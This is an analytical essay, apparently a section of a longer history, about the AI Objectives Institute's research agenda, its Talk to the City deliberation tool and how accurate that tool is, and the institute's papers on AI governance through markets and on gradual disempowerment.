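The post's guiding principle is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. AOI took the definition from a 2022 paper by Sandbrink and colleagues. AOI liked the strategy because it works without accurate forecasts, can start at any stage of a technology's development, and makes progress "without directly opposing existing incentive gradients".

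That last reason departs from Eckersley, who wanted to change the incentives by adding the terms that markets leave out. The two approaches are complementary, as AOI said, but an organization this small can't put much money into both. The post also drops his aim of reducing regulatory failures as well as market failures.

AOI added existential risk to Eckersley's plan. It described reducing that risk as a universal public good, and failure to reduce it as a failure of social coordination. This is closer to Wei Dai's view of bad outcomes as games that trap their players than to Eckersley's idea of missing terms. AOI also planned a paper that would model AI development as a repeated game. In each round, civilization uses some of its capabilities, and this either adds to or uses up the autonomy it will need in later rounds. For instance, a world where people can trust the information they get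 from machines would start the next round better off. But civilization is the only player in this game, so the model leaves out the conflicts of interest that Dai thought caused bad outcomes.

AOI grouped its research under three headings: sociotechnical alignment (making institutions and AI systems easier to govern), scalable coordination, and human autonomy. It ruled out work on making models more capable, and had no plans for purely technical alignment research. Under the first heading, it built a prototype of the Open Agency Architecture, a design that splits a problem among human or AI components. Each component is limited and checked, and people oversee the connections between them. Eckersley had argued against giving a powerful system a single utility function, so he might have liked this design.

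The post may leave out markets partly because many of its readers came to the forum for AI safety. AOI's published priorities in this period began with the "alignment of markets, AI, and other optimizers", and its projects included a comparative study called Markets as Learning Optimizers. That title almost summarizes Eckersley's theory, but it is unclear whether the study produced any results.

### Mindful Mirror and Lucid Lens

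AOI had three prototypes in March 2023: Talk to the City, Mindful Mirror and Lucid Lens. Lucid Lens was meant to help people understand where a piece of content came from and what its makers intended. AOI still listed it as a project later, but it is hard to establish whether anyone outside the institute used it.

Mindful Mirror probably became Moral Mirror, a prototype for journaling and self-discovery with an AI's help. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute gave AOI a grant for Moral Mirror and Talk to the City, and AOI's later project list includes Moral Mirror but not Mindful Mirror. Either name would suit a journaling tool, and AOI was small enough that it probably didn't build two similar ones. This is an inference from names and dates, since AOI doesn't seem to have explained the change. Despite the grant, Moral Mirror's later history is as obscure as that of Lucid Lens.

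Both projects were about individuals, while Eckersley's plan was about large systems. The fairly loose connection is that a market or a government can only respond to what people ask for, so people who understand their own aims give it better instructions.

### Talk to the City

Anders Sandberg, a long-standing AOI board member, wrote that Eckersley conceived Talk to the City in a discussion they had about "using AI to elicit preferences from large populations". The Japanese user nishio quotes the remark in public notes on the tool. It suited Sandberg to show continuity with Eckersley's plans, and Eckersley, the only other person he mentioned in the discussion, is dead and cannot confirm the account. Still, the claim is modest because it credits Eckersley only with the idea.

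Eckersley can't have done much of the tool's design. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), a standard description of the tool, dates the design from February 2023 and names a team of seven, including Turan, McKenzie and Gallagher. The institute's earlier product page, *Talk to the City*, names Bruno Marnette as team lead. The biographies that credit Turan personally with developing the tool therefore overstate Turan's role.

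The tool is for questions where the person asking doesn't know what the answers will be about. A union might ask its members what would improve their workplace and receive hundreds of free-text replies. A multiple-choice poll would have forced the union to guess the important topics in advance, and a focus group would have reached only a few members. Turan and McKenzie (2024), in *How can AI be used to inform policymaking?*, describe how the tool processes the replies:

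1. A language model reads all the text and writes a list of topics and subtopics.
2. The model extracts the main claims from each reply and files each claim under a subtopic, together with the passage it came from.
3. The model compares the claims within each subtopic and merges those that mean the same thing, keeping all the original passages.
4. The software sorts the topics by number of claims and produces an interactive report.

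A reader who doubts a claim can check the words it is based on. AOI said the cost was usually under $10 for about 100 paragraph-long responses.

This was at least the third version of the method. The early tool gave each cluster of opinion its own chatbot, so that a policymaker could question a simulated citizens' assembly. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, described it in a transcript on SayIt as a conversation with participants' avatars. In *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Turan called chat "just what we know so far" and expected better interfaces to replace it. Moving to quotations was an improvement because a chatbot can invent an opinion that nobody in the group holds, and a policymaker would have trouble noticing.

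By autumn 2023 Talk to the City was drawing maps, and *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains how. A language model extracted the arguments, and the software turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Clustering algorithms then grouped arguments with similar numbers, and a language model could label each group. *Recursive Public* compares this with Polis, an older tool that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements. Grouping ideas instead is more useful when people who disagree about politics share a priority.

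In the 2024 version, the topics come first and the claims have to fit them. This makes reports tidier but gives more power to whoever writes the instructions. AOI recommended the tool to leaders who "want to avoid imposing frames", yet one of the settings AOI found most useful lets the report's creator suggest the main themes. If a union leader suggests "pay" and "hours", for example, the report will probably be about those topics.

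#### Uses in Taiwan and with Chatham House

Recursive Public was a pilot by the London think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and AOI, with money from OpenAI. Its three cohorts had 1,067 participants, and the agenda-setting exercise on AI governance produced 389 statements. Before mapping them, the team removed any statement that had five or fewer votes or on which fewer than 75% of voters gave the same answer, which left 250. An analyst then named the clusters by hand. Digital rights, AI and power, and conservation had the most agreement, and geopolitics had much less.

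The filter removed the most disputed statements before anyone looked at the map, so even the "divisive" clusters contain only statements on which most voters agreed. The sample matters more than the filter. The team recruited the international cohort through its website, social media, newsletters and professional contacts. About half of this group lived in the UK, half worked in or around AI, and roughly 65% were men. One theme the analyst found was a call for values in AI development that look beyond "capitalist, profit-seeking, extractive ontologies". Mowshowitz would have recognized that as a political agenda. AOI hadn't written it, but the reader, in this case OpenAI, still gets an unrepresentative group's politics when a tool summarizes that group faithfully.

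The largest body of text in Turan and McKenzie's case studies came from Taiwan's AI Assembly, a series of five workshops in 2023 with more than 400 participants and over 2,000 recorded opinions. The report included themes that spanned workshops, such as the effects of AI on society and culture, which an analyst working from the official agenda might have missed. But it was long, and for at least one topic the model generated the maximum of ten subtopics.

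The merging step could also introduce errors. One participant asked whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer hospital trips for patients. Another asked whether technology would reduce the number of people who accompany patients. In one version of the report, the model combined these questions into a claim that technology may reduce how often caregivers visit the hospital, which neither participant had asked about.

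The tool spread beyond AOI's own projects. According to nishio, people used it in Japan in 2024 to analyse public comments on AI and copyright, and Nippon TV used it in an election programme. Carnegie Endowment (2026) listed it alongside Polis and vTaiwan as an example of AI helping deliberation to scale.

#### How accurate the reports are

AOI's most careful test of accuracy used video interviews with 12 people in Michigan, ten of whom had been in prison. The model extracted 529 claims, and each participant checked their own. They flagged 26, or 4.91%. Only seven of these were inaccurate summaries, while four were under the wrong topic and participants wanted the other 15 removed, in some cases because they were duplicates. The share flagged ranged from zero for six participants to 13.5% for one, which may partly reflect how closely each person read. In the process card, AOI gave a worse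 figure for its reports overall, saying that up to 10% of extracted opinions were redundant or misfiled.

These are AOI's own evaluations, and the Michigan error rate covers claims the model made, which participants could reject, but not anything it left out. Turan and McKenzie describe one participant who couldn't find housing after prison, moved into an abandoned house because it felt safer than the street, and repaired it over the years until the owner signed it over to her. Every version of the report left her story out of the quotations on housing. The model had reduced the subject to a need for better access to housing, which is accurate but tells a legislator almost nothing. The test used GPT-4, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still have to select which stories to include.

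Eckersley's own argument suggests another problem, which is that Goodhart's law applies once officials act on these reports, because people then gain by influencing them. The software ranks topics by the number of claims, so a campaign could push its topic up the list by sending many responses. The merging step would catch identical letters, but not 200 letters that each make a slightly different point, and a language model can write those in minutes. AOI warned against using the tool where a vote needs verified identities, but the process card doesn't list this kind of manipulation among the tool's limitations. The risk is small for a union with a membership list, but it could be serious for an open government consultation.

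Talk to the City covers one part of what Eckersley wanted. In the factory example, a government could use it to learn what people downriver mind most, perhaps the smell or the loss of fishing, before anyone designs a tax. The government would still have to work out how high to set the tax, and the owner could still build the second pipe.

### The economic strand

AOI's work on the economy was slower to appear. By May 2024 the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of projects, listed an AI Supply Chain Observatory among AOI's work. The observatory was meant to give early warning of supply chain disruptions and trace their causes. Eckersley had worried more about an economy that runs smoothly towards the wrong goal than about one that breaks down.

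Two papers from January 2025 come closer to Eckersley's subject. In one, *AI Governance through Markets*, Philip Moreira Tomei (later AOI's research director), Jain and Franklin argue that uncertainty about AI risk is a market failure, because firms neither measure the private costs of AI properly nor pay for the harm it does to others. As a complement to regulation, they propose four remedies that work through prices and contracts: insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence. All four depend on AI companies disclosing their risks in a standard form.

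Its central formula describes how a firm values a risky investment:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the expected return, σ(X) the spread of possible returns, and λ the firm's dislike of risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm can release an AI product now, with an expected return of 100 and a spread of 40, or test it first, with an expected return of 70 and a spread of 10. If λ is 0.5, releasing now has a value of 80 and testing first 65, so the firm releases. If λ is 1.5, releasing now has a value of 40 and testing first 55, so the firm tests. The two options are equal when λ is 1. Tomei and colleagues argue that firms behave during a boom as if λ were low, and that better information would bring their choices back in line with the risk they can really tolerate.

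If releasing early also did 50 of harm to outsiders, the calculation wouldn't change, because E(X) is the firm's own return. Even a perfectly informed and very cautious firm would ignore that harm. If a court made the firm pay for it, the expected return from releasing early would fall to 50, and the firm would test first even if it didn't mind risk. Insurance can spread that cost and reward safer firms with lower premiums, but only once firms are liable for the harm. In the paper's main example of insurance at work, owners of commercial buildings responded to higher premiums by fitting new roofs, which protect their own buildings rather than outsiders.

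So the formula deals best with a firm's misjudgement of its own risks, while the missing term that concerned Eckersley was mainly harm to other people. The paper mentions such harm, but the formula gives the firm no reason to count it.

They also differ from him on measurement. They want to turn complicated risks into standard metrics, such as a company's quarterly spending on computing for safety work. They blame inconsistent metrics for the greenwashing that ESG funds encouraged. Consistent metrics would make companies easier to compare, but would also give them all the same target. Even with standard metrics, a company could relabel ordinary testing as safety work, much as the factory owner sent waste around the sensor.

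The other paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), is closer to his theory, but AOI has less claim to it. Turan was the fourth of six authors and listed both AOI and Metaculus as his affiliations. The paper argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any sudden takeover by AI. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human labour and thought. As AI replaces people, the control that comes from being needed weakens, even if every formal right survives. These changes can reinforce one another, since economic power shapes politics and culture.

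Suppose the people downriver also work at the factory, and their illness costs the owner $40,000 a month under the dirty process and $5,000 under the clean one. The dirty process now earns the owner $60,000 and the clean one $65,000, so the owner chooses the clean one without any tax. If machines replace the workers, the profits go back to $100,000 and $70,000, and the owner switches to the dirty process. The owner's goal is the same in both cases, but while the owner needed healthy workers, that need stood in for the missing term.

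In his forum comments, Eckersley described terms that markets had always lacked. Kulveit and colleagues extend his parallel by describing protections that markets could lose. They also apply "alignment" to economies, cultures and states as well as to AI, as he would have done.

One criticism, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that scenarios of this kind assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. If the same changes also damaged the economies that pay for chips and electricity, progress might slow. This objection is stronger against scenarios of general collapse than against the factory scenario, in which production continues without workers.

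### The self-description in 2026

In March 2026, the AI Objectives Institute (AOI) was hiring economists, engineers and writers, and its home page called it a lab "decoding and realigning the incentives that determine AI futures". The home page's description also refers to free markets. That seems to be a later addition, because a nearly identical description in the Civic Tech Field Guide, from May 2024 or earlier, doesn't mention them. Another description from about the same time, on the P2P Foundation's wiki, calls AOI a lab "building AI tools for coordination and deliberation".

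This could be a return to Eckersley's first theme after two years of building software. The forum post that left out markets, the 2025 papers and the search for economists all fit that reading. But AOI never stopped describing markets or economic systems as part of its work. The study of markets as optimizers and the supply chain project date from the years when Talk to the City got most of the attention.

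AOI probably kept the theme as a goal throughout but produced little on it for a time. Between 2022 and 2024, the vast majority of AOI's documented results came from Talk to the City, and its main economic paper did not appear until 2025. A substantial result from the markets study before 2025 would be evidence against this view.

The revived agenda is also narrower than the one Eckersley proposed. He wanted lessons to pass both ways between AI research and markets, so that AI research might help repair markets. Tomei and colleagues use markets to make AI safer, and AOI's new slogan presents incentives as serving "AI futures". *Gradual Disempowerment* does treat the economy as something that can be misaligned, but only one of its six authors was from AOI.
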